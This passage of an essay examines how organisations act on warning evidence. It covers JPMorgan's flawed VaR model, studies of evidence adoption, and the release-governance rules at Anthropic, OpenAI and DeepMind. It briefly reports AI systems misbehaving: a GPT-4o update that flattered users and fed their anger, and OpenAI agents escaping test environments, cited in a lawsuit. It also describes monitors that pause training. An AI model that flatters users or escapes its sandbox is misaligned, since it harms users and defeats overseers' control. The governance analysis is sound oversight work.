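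The bank limited the office's risk partly through value at risk (VaR), here an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 5% of days. In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit and helped push the whole bank over its own. Senior managers temporarily raised the bank's limit, and at the end of the month the office switched to a new model. According to a March 2013 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the switch cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. That put the office back under its $95 million limit, although the traders had sold nothing.

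Staff in the office argued that the old model overstated the risk, which was a legitimate reason to replace it. But the analyst who built the new model worked for the trading side and had never built a VaR model. The new model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. The bank's model reviewers knew about some of these weaknesses but approved it anyway, under pressure to finish quickly.

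One of the spreadsheets also had a mistake in it. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that a faulty formula had lowered the VaR. The bank's own report, from January 2013, explains how. To measure how much a rate had moved, the analyst meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates:

intended: (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

in the spreadsheet: (new − old) / (new + old)

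If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended formula gives 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%. It halved every movement it handled, which made the market look half as volatile. VaR also fell by half, but the mistake may not explain the whole fall, because the bank couldn't establish how many of the calculations were affected. In May the bank went back to the old model and revised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

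An error that doubled the VaR would probably not have lasted as long, because the traders would have complained at once and someone would have checked the formula. Nobody in the office had a similar reason to question a number that let them keep trading, and by the end of March the traders' net position had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion.

Other warnings reached the office during those months. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of its risk limits between January and April. In February another of the bank's risk measures estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, close to what it eventually lost. A senior risk officer in the unit called the numbers "garbage". Government examiners stationed at the bank also had reports of the breaches but did little with them at the time.

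The risk officers were badly placed to object because in practice they worked for the head of the office whose trades they were checking, and the office's chief risk officer was new to the job. JPMorgan Chase's report says there were too few risk staff and that some didn't feel able to ask hard questions or take their concerns higher. The bank's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) had already called the office's judgement, execution and escalation poor.

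The bank's report has a similar weakness. A senior executive who worked for Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, led the inquiry. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, noticed that the report described its view of Dimon as consistent with Dimon's own conclusions about himself. That doesn't discredit its findings about the spreadsheet, which embarrassed the bank, but its verdict on who was responsible deserves more suspicion. The Senate's account is the better source on responsibility because its investigators had the bank's emails and recorded calls and didn't work for Dimon.

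### Choosing the method by its result

The traders also changed how they valued their positions. Dealers quote a range of prices for a derivative, and the London team had usually chosen the middle. As losses mounted, the team moved towards the end of the range that made them look smaller. By mid-March, one trader had calculated in a spreadsheet that the difference between these valuations and the midpoint was $432 million. The traders could defend each price as within the dealers' range, and the bank's controllers at first accepted the prices. The bank later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million.

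Suppose an analyst has five reasonable ways to estimate a risk. Each is right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 20. If the true value is 100, the lowest of the five estimates will average about 77. An analyst who always reports the lowest therefore understates the risk by about 23% on average, even though every method is sound. A reviewer who checks only whether the chosen method is sound will approve the estimate every time.

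Asking again has much the same effect. If each new review has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, a manager who orders up to five independent reviews and stops at the first favourable one has a 41% chance of getting the model cleared. Asking for more work is often reasonable, but it becomes a problem when managers do so only after bad news.

AI evaluations involve many such choices, including how many attempts to give a model, which version to test and how long to spend on elicitation. For example, Astra's score on OpenAI's biology test was above or below the threshold for concern depending on how OpenAI counted the model's refusals. OpenAI published both scores, but a team that saw both and had to report only one could have chosen whether the model appeared above or below the threshold.

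### What separation fixes, and what it costs

JPMorgan responded partly by strengthening the reporting line from the office's risk staff to the bank's central risk department, which protects risk officers' pay and promotion from the traders. Researchers have since measured whether banks with more powerful risk officers took less risk. Butler similarly recommended that the chair of the committee that writes Britain's intelligence assessments be someone "demonstrably beyond influence", and so probably in their last job. A person who expects no further promotion has less to lose by disagreeing, as Blackett had less to lose than Dickins.

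Independent validation and formal dissent have a more mixed record, because both were in place before these failures. In April 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance calling for people independent of a model's developers and users to challenge it. JPMorgan had such reviewers, and they approved the new VaR model nine months later. Senators could read the State Department's dissent on Iraq in the estimate, but they didn't have to take it into account when they voted. These procedures seem to work only if the reviewer can delay the decision or the decision owner has to answer the objection.

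Staff had told Dimon and other executives in January that the new model would sharply cut the office's VaR, so transparency alone wasn't enough either. A stricter rule would have kept the old limit and the old model in force until someone outside the office had explained why the two models gave different figures. An AI developer could apply this rule whenever a team changes a test after a worrying result.

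Separating analysts from decision-makers also has drawbacks, which Kent admitted and Kendall thought too great. Davis describes how the CIA's analysts became more inward-looking and self-satisfied in the 1960s and 1970s, after the agency had moved from central Washington to the Virginia suburbs. Many assumed that policymakers would read good work even if analysts never asked them what they needed. Risk staff who sit far from a trading desk may likewise misunderstand its positions, and an AI evaluator who never talks to the people training a model may test an outdated version.

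Davis proposed separating the roles more than the people. He suggested lending analysts to policy offices, for a year or two or even for a day, provided that nobody presented their work there as an intelligence assessment. He also thought independence gave analysts some access, since Congress is more likely to trust analysts outside the administration's policy team. An AI developer could similarly let evaluators work beside the training team while someone outside that team decides their pay and promotion. Kent would have worried that the evaluators would still socialize with the people whose launch they might delay.

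## What has research measured about when evidence is used?

The failures at NASA, JPMorgan and the intelligence agencies are well documented because they ended badly. They show how decision owners can ignore or distort evidence, but not how often this happens, since few people investigate when a warning is heeded and nothing goes wrong. To measure how often it happens, researchers would have to list every test an organisation ran and check what it did after each one, which few have done.

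### What cities did with their own trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested whether a new or reworded letter, email or other message would get more people to do something the city wanted, such as pay an overdue bill or turn up for a police entrance exam. The cities designed the messages with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services. The team shared its records of failed trials as well as successful ones.

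Conditions for using the results were unusually good. The messages were cheap, the evidence came from the city's own residents, and officials had dealt with legal and political objections before each trial began. On average, the messages raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15% to 17%.

Starting in March 2021, the researchers spent a year asking every department what it had sent since its trial. The cities had adopted a tested message after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. The adoption rate was 30% for trials with a statistically significant improvement and 25% for the others. The size of the improvement seemed to matter more. Adoption rose from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

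There were too few trials to rule out a sizeable effect from the strength of the evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between 30% and 25% runs from roughly −15 to +26 percentage points.

A much better predictor of adoption was whether the city was already sending the message before the trial. Cities adopted 67% of the changes to existing messages and 12% of the new messages, a gap of 55 percentage points. The 118 people the researchers had asked to forecast the results, mostly academics and staff of similar teams, expected a gap of 11 points on average.

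The percentages in the paper imply these counts:

| | Significant improvement | No significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Existing message | 9 of 10 adopted | 5 of 11 adopted |
| New message | 1 of 23 adopted | 5 of 29 adopted |

The top row suggests that cities used evidence when they had a routine for acting on it, though a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. In the bottom row, good results made cities hardly more likely to adopt a message. They even passed up two new messages that had raised the response rate by more than 20 percentage points.

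### Why did an existing message matter so much?

DellaVigna and colleagues mainly blame organisational inertia. A city that sends a tax letter every year already has people and a process for sending it, so adopting a better version only means changing the words. If the city created the letter for a trial, someone has to decide afterwards to keep sending it and find staff. Cities that didn't adopt a new message sent nothing, which fits this explanation. If they had disliked the wording, some would presumably have sent a different version.

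Nobody randomly assigned the trials to existing or new messages, so the gap could have another cause. Postage doesn't explain it, because the gap was about the same for online messages. The gap also appears between trials within the same city, which is evidence against the explanation that better-run cities both send more messages and adopt more results. But that comparison depends on only 36 trials in ten cities, and departments in one city can differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

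Forgetting the results doesn't seem to have been a major obstacle. Several city employees mentioned the findings years later, and 14 of 15 remembered them correctly. Officials surveyed about what would help them adopt successful messages rated priority from senior decision-makers highest, and stronger evidence and reminders lowest.

If the cities had adopted every message with a positive effect, and the effects had lasted, they would have improved their outcomes by an average of 2.7 percentage points. They gained about 0.9 points. A trial can also influence an organisation that doesn't adopt what it tested. After 22% of the trials, officials reported using similar ideas elsewhere or running more experiments, more often when the results were statistically significant. These reports are less reliable because the researchers couldn't check most of them against a particular letter.

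Adoption rates in other settings vary widely. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study of 41 development projects funded by the US government, of which 24% grew to reach more than a million people. Projects that used existing distribution channels were three times as likely to spread, though they may also have been cheaper. In China, 54% of 633 policy experiments led to a national policy. The choice of test sites and extra effort by local politicians probably made the Chinese policies look more effective than they were, so a high adoption rate isn't necessarily a sign of good decisions.

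### Telling mayors about research

The American cities already had the results, whereas *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when decision-makers learn something new. The experiment involved the mayors of 1,818 Brazilian municipalities at a convention. The researchers invited a randomly chosen 881 of them to a 45-minute session about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came.

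A mayor's attendance made the municipality 10 percentage points more likely to be using reminder letters 15 to 24 months later. Among municipalities that received no invitation, 32% used them. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the invitations raised use by only about 4 points, or about 33 extra municipalities for 881 invitations.

The researchers chose whom to invite at random, so this experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the study of American cities. It is less clear whether the mayors responded to the research, to just hearing about the letters, or to being reminded that unpaid taxes were a problem. A recommendation without research might have worked as well. The session didn't increase the use of financial incentives for taxpayers, which is some evidence against the idea that it only drew attention to taxes. The letters were cheap and easy to send, so the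 experiment is weak evidence of how research affects policies that are expensive or that powerful people oppose.

DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session was much more persuasive in municipalities that already sent a letter and only had to change its wording. The estimate matches their own result, but it is imprecise, and a different model fits the data about as well.

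Hjort and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether studies of programmes for young children changed the beliefs of 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors. The officials were willing to give up something of value to see the results, and gave more weight to larger studies. On average, they moved their estimates towards the studies' findings, but about a quarter didn't change theirs at all.

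### How officials read a new result

Someone who accepts a result can still give it too much or too little weight. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested this on 400 government officials, aid staff and researchers, most of whom they met at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank events. Participants estimated how much a programme such as free school meals would raise school enrolment, and said how likely they thought each possible effect was. They then saw invented study results and gave a new estimate. The results were randomly chosen to be better or worse than the participant expected, and to have wide, narrow or no confidence intervals.

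The weight each person gave to the new result is k in this formula:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

Someone who ignores the result has a k of 0, and someone who accepts it completely has a k of 1. A rational person's k depends on how precise the result is compared with what they already knew, and it is the same for good and bad news.

Participants gave more weight to good news than to bad, by about 0.17 on average. For example, suppose someone expects a gain of 3 points and has a k of 0.4 for bad news and 0.57 for good. A result of 5 would raise their estimate to 4.1, but a result of 1 would lower it only to 2.2. Over several studies, this unequal weighting would make a programme look better than the evidence justified.

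This finding is weaker than it sounds. Only 55% of the values of k were between 0 and 1, so many participants were either using another method or having trouble recording their answers. Among those with a k between 0 and 1, the difference was only 0.08 and wasn't statistically significant. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, but the evidence for this is even weaker. They did take some account of uncertainty when dividing real money between programmes, giving 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers if the results had wide intervals.

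Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people give more weight to good news than to bad. Hjort and colleagues found little sign of this bias among Brazilian officials, though their estimate was imprecise. Barron, in *Belief Updating*, found no bias in a laboratory experiment where good news meant only more money, and the average participant was close to the rational answer. Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, found a strong difference between reactions to good and bad news, and noted that earlier studies differ even on its direction. None of these experiments repeated Vivalt and Coville's design, so they don't directly confirm or refute that study's findings.

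Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between officials and researchers, so expertise in research may not protect people from bias. Officials, however, started with higher expectations and more confidence, despite knowing less about the programmes. People responded better to information about precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals.

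### Risk officers and bank losses

Banks offer some evidence on whether giving analysts more power prevents large losses, which experiments on letters and school meals can't show, because many banks have a chief risk officer who is supposed to stop traders and executives from taking too much risk. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 American bank holding companies that together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

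Ellul and Yerramilli scored each bank's risk management every year from 1994 to 2009. Four of the score's six parts measure the chief risk officer's importance: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two measure whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had experience in finance and whether the committee met more often than average. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the danger of large losses by the average fall in the bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year, or about 13 days.

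Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had smaller falls on their worst days during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits relative to their assets. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score tended to be followed by smaller falls the next year, even when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time and allowed for changes in its size and finances.

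The score is a rough measure of power. American companies had to publish pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the chief risk officer was among them in only about a fifth of cases, so the researchers had to fill in a figure for the rest. The score also leaves out whether the risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive, so it can't be used to tell which arrangement is better. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, up from 40% in 1994, yet some still did much worse than others. The title may mean little if the risk officer in practice works for the people taking the risks, as happened in the London Whale case.

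### Did strong risk officers cause the smaller losses?

A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer. Lower risk and powerful risk officers would then be correlated even if the officers never stopped a trade, and a reckless bank that appointed one would be no safer. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of this in what banks did after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. The banks whose share prices fell most in 1998 did not strengthen their risk management the most, as they should have if banks learned from their losses. Their risk-management scores stayed lower than other banks' over the following decade, which fits a lasting difference in culture.

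Causation could also run the other way, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more need of a strong risk officer. This would make strong risk officers look less useful than they are. Banks with larger derivatives trading operations did have higher scores.

Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of a constant culture, but not of a change in attitude. After a frightening loss, a bank's leaders might cut their risks and promote the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli used further statistical methods to address this and concluded that such changes can't entirely explain their results. But they think the risk function and the bank's attitude to risk both matter in practice and are very difficult to separate. In a later survey of the research, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), Ellul concluded that a strong risk function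 can limit large losses if it is compatible with the bank's business model and culture. An AI developer that gave its evaluators more authority might likewise benefit only if its leaders already wanted to hear about risks.

### How far do these findings apply to AI developers?

DellaVigna and colleagues knew of no comprehensive data on what companies do with the results of their own experiments, partly because companies have commercial reasons to keep those results private. The forecasters in their study expected companies to use evidence more than cities do. The researchers suspected that inertia affects companies too, except where software automatically adopts whichever version of a product does best.

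Inertia probably affects AI developers too, but its effect may be different. A city that did nothing after a trial went back to sending no letter, whereas a developer that does nothing after a worrying test result will often launch as planned. The outcome depends on what the company's rules make the default. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts during training, the default is to pause, so inertia favours caution.

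The cities study suggests that developers will use a result more readily if it fits into something they already do. A change that helps an existing monitor catch more attacks is like a better version of a letter the city already sends every year. If evaluators show that the company needs a new kind of monitoring, someone has to find staff and money for it, so even strong evidence may not get it adopted.

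Inertia is probably less important in the decision to release a major model. City officials said they lacked attention from senior leaders, but a major release gets plenty of it. The bigger obstacle is likely to be the expense of acting on bad news. The studies of letters barely address this, because changing a letter, unlike delaying a model, costs almost nothing. The American officials had also settled any serious objections before their trials started, so their trials don't provide evidence about what happens when a result creates new opposition.

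How individuals read a result may depend less on the institution, but Vivalt and Coville's participants judged invented studies, and most had no personal stake in the programmes described. AI executives judge their own company's product, usually after discussion with colleagues. Barron noted that earlier evidence of a bias towards good news came from beliefs about oneself, whereas his experiment involved only money. A launch involves both money and pride, so a developer's leaders might well give too much weight to a reassuring test, but we can't tell from these experiments how much too much.

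Repeating the cities study at an AI developer would be difficult even with full access. A company that made ten major release decisions a year would need more than seven years to reach 73, and its models, tests and leaders would have changed by then. Public records would give a misleading sample, because a developer usually publishes a system card for a model it releases but may say nothing about one it abandons.

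Researchers also couldn't easily tell which decisions had been good ones. A bank has about 13 worst days every year, but the AI harms that matter most may be so rare that a developer never experiences one. If a developer ignored ten separate warnings, each with a 2% chance of leading to a disaster, it would still have an 82% chance of avoiding disaster. Its record would then look the same as that of a developer whose ten warnings were all false alarms.

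## Who decides on test results inside AI developers?

Outsiders can examine a developer's rules for responding to warnings even if they can't tell from its record how well it responds. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish who drafts the advice on a model, who makes the decision and what the board hears about it. These rules give people formal authority, but they don't establish whether anyone would use it to delay a launch. JPMorgan's model reviewers also had formal authority, and they still approved the faulty risk model.

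### How Anthropic decides

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026, and the company had revised it four times by July. Under this policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its own experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead.

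The comments accompany the report, so the people making the decision can read the objections themselves. NASA headquarters could not do this in 1985, because a warning about cold O-rings had been reduced to one reassuring line by the time it arrived.

The decision needs both people's approval, so the officer should be able to block it by refusing. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and it doesn't specify who can appoint or dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can do both, the officer is no more independent than JPMorgan's risk staff were.

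After the chief executive and the officer approve the report, it normally goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that is supposed to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. It announced in July that Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, had joined them. The board and the Trust must approve a report themselves only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

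In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, Anthropic has to arrange a full outside review only if both the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important and the report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A model passes if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also passes if the pace of AI progress has doubled, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Few models are likely to meet that standard soon after a second opinion becomes relevant.

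An outside review can also come too late to affect the decision. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive more than a month after the chief executive has decided. Anthropic says it will try to finish future outside reviews before the board's review.

Risk reports don't accompany each new model, so many decisions are made between reports. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it publishes a separate analysis. For a model used only internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. Staff may therefore use such a model for weeks before outsiders can read the company's reasoning.

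### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Before version 3, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It now argues that keeping this commitment could make the world less safe. If it paused while other companies carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation hasn't yet arisen.

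Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which require that it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold. If it also has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The first promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

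These promises shift the burden of proof, as NASA's managers did the night before the Challenger launch. Under the old pledge, doubt about the safeguards was a reason to wait. Anthropic now has to wait only if it has good evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it often won't have enough. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with a careless competitor.

Anthropic would then have to explain in its risk report how the comparison with competitors affected its decision. If that comparison played a major role, the board and the Trust would have to agree. So a limit on what the company may do has largely become a rule about who must approve its decisions. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, which an April revision made explicit after readers found the wording unclear (Anthropic, 2026).

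Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's approach to AI legislation, listed the dropped commitments among the decisions that made him question what the company stands for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and aggressively blocking biology requests. The exchange appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a thezvi blog post from the autumn of 2026. Amodei's examples are evidence that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for safety, but they don't answer the objection about commitments, because a pledge matters most when the company would rather not keep it.

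The research organisation GovAI was more sympathetic. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments the company won't follow. But GovAI also worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The first point depends on whether Anthropic would have broken the old pledge under pressure, which nobody can know because it dropped the pledge before the situation arose.

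The old pledges were meant to stop dangerous models, but *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the original idea with METR, explains that they were also meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A company that couldn't train its next model without a certain protection would have a strong reason to build that protection. Anthropic now tries to create this pressure with a public roadmap of safety goals, and it grades its own progress on them. Missing a goal would be embarrassing but wouldn't by itself hold up a model, so the pressure is probably weaker.

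### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly, since the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations to the leadership. The Preparedness Framework lets the leadership decide without the group, so the group can't hold up a launch by withholding its advice. If the two disagree, the leadership's decision stands unless the board reverses it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review decisions, but it can't act on a disagreement it doesn't know about.

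A test result rarely settles the matter by itself. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, before testing begins analysts set a score that would suggest a model might have reached a higher level of risk. A lower score can help to rule that out. A higher one leads to more evidence, from sources such as attacks by human experts or expensive outside tests, and then to a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, with no final action fixed in advance.

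Two other practices limit this discretion. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, as it did with Astra in August. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that justification, much as nuclear regulators identify the assumptions that could reverse a conclusion. If one of those changes happens, analysts can point to the record.

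After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI added a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that conclusions at these stages "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. Outsiders can't tell whether "may" means that routine cases don't need senior attention or that important cases sometimes go ahead without the group.

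OpenAI has automated some urgent decisions rather than leaving them to executives. If a research model reaches the internet, the company's monitoring system alerts security staff and pauses the work without needing a manager's approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Disagreements over whether to disclose a safety incident go to the Safety Advisory Group, according to the same report.

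### Rewriting the rules while using them

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connected the rewrite with Astra's approach to the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI denied that it was responding only to the Hugging Face breach. It said models were reaching thresholds it had first outlined years earlier, in a document that dates largely from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

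OpenAI kept using its existing framework while this work went on. On September 1, it judged Astra to be Critical under that framework. In November, the company was still rating new models High or Critical, the levels in the April 2025 version.

Developers have good reasons to revise a threshold as models approach it, because analysts learn only then whether it describes the right danger. But a company about to cross a threshold also has the most to gain from moving it. Anthropic's July revision, for example, clarified that a model wouldn't pass the automated-research threshold if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically while overall progress stayed constant for other reasons. That may well be the better definition, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach.

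It therefore matters who can change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic publishes the new version and a list of changes by the day it takes effect. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company presents major changes to the board's committee "for oversight" and has up to 30 days after an update to publish the changes and its reasons. Anthropic's directors have a clearer chance to refuse a change than OpenAI's do.

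| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the advice | Internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it | Staff test the model and the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The leadership, with or without the group's advice |
| What the board does | Receives the report after approval, but must approve it if the case relies heavily on comparison with competitors | Oversees decisions through a committee and can reverse them |
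| What outsiders can read | Risk reports with some redactions, and system cards | System cards and summaries of safeguards |
| What happens in a disagreement | No stated procedure if the two decision owners disagree | The leadership's decision stands unless the board reverses it |

### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind divides the authority among committees. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, it named three internal councils as examples of bodies that could approve its response when a model neared a dangerous level of capability, but didn't specify which would make the final decision. In September 2025, it extended its reviews of safety cases from public launches to some large internal deployments. Committees can bring in more expertise than two executives, but it is harder to hold anyone responsible for the decision.

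Most developers make broadly similar promises, which differ mostly in how specific they are. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the elements developers' policies share, along with commitments to halt development if safeguards aren't ready.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

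Companies' typical promises fell furthest short of the best ones in governance. The median governance score was 20%, while a company that copied the best practices among the 12 companies would have scored 75%. Few frameworks gave anyone the job of challenging management. Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive risk officer because it described its Responsible Scaling Officer in detail. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the other eight companies scored zero. Seven of the 12 also scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could have checked whether managers received accurate reports and followed the rules.

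Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major actions like pausing development, and left it unclear who could veto a decision. With such wording, outsiders can't predict what companies will do or show afterwards that they broke a promise.

These scores are for documents, and they came out before Anthropic dropped its pledge and introduced risk reports. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what their written commitments say, and that the scores mostly reflect whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. A company could raise its score by giving someone the title of risk officer, though the experience of banks suggests that the title alone may mean little. A company with a vague framework would get a low score even if it delayed a launch whenever its analysts were worried.

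### What the law requires

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have legal duties under the EU's AI Act. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice and giving the AI Office their safety framework. Developers that sign agree to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking the most serious risks, but they can choose who decides on a release.

OpenAI's response shows that legal duty and real power can lie with different people. Its Irish subsidiary is the official provider of its most capable models in the EU, so the subsidiary's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. This formally gives a second board a role, but it is much less clear whether these directors could stop a launch that the American leadership wanted.

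California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers both public and internal use of their models. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines make published rules harder to ignore, but they also give companies a reason to promise less, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

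Some developers now keep their legal commitments and their more ambitious policies in separate documents. OpenAI's legal framework covers its released models, but covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. According to Calvin, Anthropic's equivalent contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the law gives the least protection at the stage where an AI agent can have access to the company's own code and systems.

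New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California in requiring developers to publish their safety rules. Illinois has also passed an audit law, which could let outsiders check what a company says about itself.

In September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. These measures could fill some of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found, but the accord is voluntary.

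A court could also impose rules on a company. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments, and asked the court to require safeguards, EconoTimes reported. Such an order would be stronger than OpenAI's own framework because the company's leadership couldn't rewrite it.

### Authority in practice

The best public evidence of how these rules work comes from the companies themselves. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and reported several lapses. It finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and taking the best. Anthropic judged that the lapses added minimal risk. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed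 work.

People inside the company seem to have taken the deadline seriously enough to record a three-day delay. The episode also shows that a company can respond to a lapse by relaxing the rule, with a reasonable explanation. About once a year, Anthropic now commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures. The review doesn't cover whether its decisions were good, so a badly reasoned release could pass if the right people had approved it.

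Outsiders would learn more from cases in which leaders overruled their advisers, as in NASA's openly disputed launch of Discovery in 2006. Anthropic sends internal criticism of a risk report to the board and the Trust, but its policy doesn't require it to publish that criticism. OpenAI's legal framework also doesn't require it to publish advice that its leaders rejected. A public record with no overruled advisers could therefore mean that the leaders always followed their advice, that the advisers never objected, or that the company kept the disagreement private.

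Employees are better placed to tell these apart. Anthropic shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 of them, though until July it had promised to share them with all staff with regular security clearance. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board gets a quarterly summary of these breach reports. At least one board member must receive any complaint about the officer. The policy has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive, who makes the final decision with the officer.

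## When have test results changed what an AI developer did?

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release because it had done badly in the company's safety tests. This is probably the clearest public case of test results stopping a launch at a major AI developer. Two years earlier, some of the company's safety staff had complained that their tests never had a chance of stopping a launch.

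### A launch party before the tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests for catastrophic risks had begun. The testers finished in a week, and some said they felt pressure to hurry. A member of the testing team agreed that the schedule was too tight, while a spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners.

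OpenAI describes what sounds like more thorough testing in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked with versions of the model for several months before launch. Both accounts can be right, because the outside testers looked for a wide range of problems, while the rushed week was spent testing for the most severe dangers.

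The Wall Street Journal later reported that the first results came from incomplete data, and that a fuller analysis after the launch put the model above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. In the system card it published in August, OpenAI rated the persuasion risk as borderline medium and the other risks as low. Its rules at the time allowed it to release a medium-risk model, so a slower process might have led to the same decision. But if test results can't delay a launch, a company can only use them to fix problems afterwards.

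### The update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually candid about how the update came to be released.

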